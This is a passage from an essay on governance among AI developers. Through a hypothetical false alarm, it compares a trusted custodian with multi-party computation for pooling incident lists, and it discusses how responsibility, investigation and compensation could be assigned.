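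The developers could copy much of this. Each could post a commitment within a day of finding a serious incident, and later prove that it had sent the affected owner a notice matching the record. The main difference is that every surveillance request involves at least two organisations, which can report each other, while an incident inside D's own network may have no outside witness. In that case, nobody outside D would notice if it posted nothing.

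### Following the false alarm

With a custodian, A's complaint is fairly simple to investigate. The custodian opens the lists and finds the address on A's, B's and D's. A and B can show that a machine at that address contacted them and that it belongs to a harmless scanning company. D's logs don't contain the address. D says one of its staff copied it from a commercial list of suspicious servers and didn't know the rules allowed only first-hand sightings.

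The custodian has to decide whether to believe this. It might question the employee, or check whether D had copied other entries from the same list. It also has to explain why it didn't check D's logs before sending the alert. Its director can apologise to A, and its contract may require it or its insurer to pay part of the $2 million. But the custodian is investigating its own mistake, and A has to rely on its account of what the lists contained.

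With MPC, the developers need a panel of investigators, ideally one they appointed before the first run. An auditor checks the public record and finds that nobody cheated in the protocol. Engineers from both blocs then run the program on test lists that include the disputed address, and it works correctly. If the fault appeared only with the real lists, the developers would have to open them or leave the cause unexplained.

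The panel next asks all five developers about this one address. A, B and D open their entries, while C and E prove that they didn't list it. So far the evidence is better than the custodian's, because A can check all of it. Then the panel asks D for its logs. D gives the same account of the commercial list, and the panel must again decide whether to believe it.

Who pays depends on the agreement. Without D's entry there would have been only two sightings and no alert, but the same is true of A's and B's entries. A also chose to halt its service for two days when a few hours might have been enough. One reasonable rule would make D pay if it planted the address deliberately, and otherwise split the loss among the developers. A fund with $400,000 from each developer would just cover the loss.

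*Accountability and Identifiability* covers both punishments that take effect automatically and those that an authority must impose. If each developer paid a deposit, a program could confiscate it when an auditor's check failed. A program couldn't do this fairly for a false entry, because somebody must first decide whether the entry was false and whether D knew. The developers could have an arbitration panel decide. The United States and China have both joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards in commercial disputes. But courts can refuse on public policy grounds, and either government might see an order to produce incident logs as a threat to national security.

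D can apologise for the entry and A can apologise to its customers for the shutdown, but nobody apologises for sending the alert unchecked, because nobody was responsible for checking it. If D's sighting had been genuine, the rule would have been at fault, and the people who approved a threshold of three with no exception for internet scanners would owe A an explanation.

### Nobody to blame, or better records?

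Critics of removing the custodian can point to how political scientists define accountability. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises a survey by Staffan Lindberg, who found five elements in the concept:

- somebody who has to give an account
- an area of responsibility
- somebody to whom they owe the account
- that person's right to demand an explanation
- the right to punish a failure to give one.

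A custodian supplies the first two by taking the job, and a contract can supply the rest. The custodian can also answer for mistakes that no individual made. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes how an organisation's leaders take responsibility for errors in the way it works, as government ministers do before parliament. A protocol has no leaders to do this. If five developers each follow it correctly and the result is still harmful, each can truthfully say that it did what the others had agreed to.

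Defenders of protocols can reply that custodians often avoid blame too, especially when they keep secrets. American courts are custodians of their sealed orders, and Smith complained that outsiders couldn't tell how well they did the job. A custodian also controls most of the evidence about its own conduct. It can lose a file, or refuse to release one because it is confidential. A public log and commitments would make it much harder to alter the record unnoticed, and would let an outsider check some of it without anyone's permission.

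The defenders are right about the records, but the dispute between A and D was about what one of D's employees knew when he copied an address, which the protocol didn't record and a signed message can't settle. The critics' objection is easier to meet, because the developers can assign responsibility when they sign the agreement. Each developer could name a senior employee who is responsible for its entries. The blocs could also name the people who approve the software and the alert rule, and require them to explain any failure to the panel. These people wouldn't need to see the lists. The panel would need to see the disputed entries and the logs behind them, so the blocs would still have to find a few people whom both trust to see that material.
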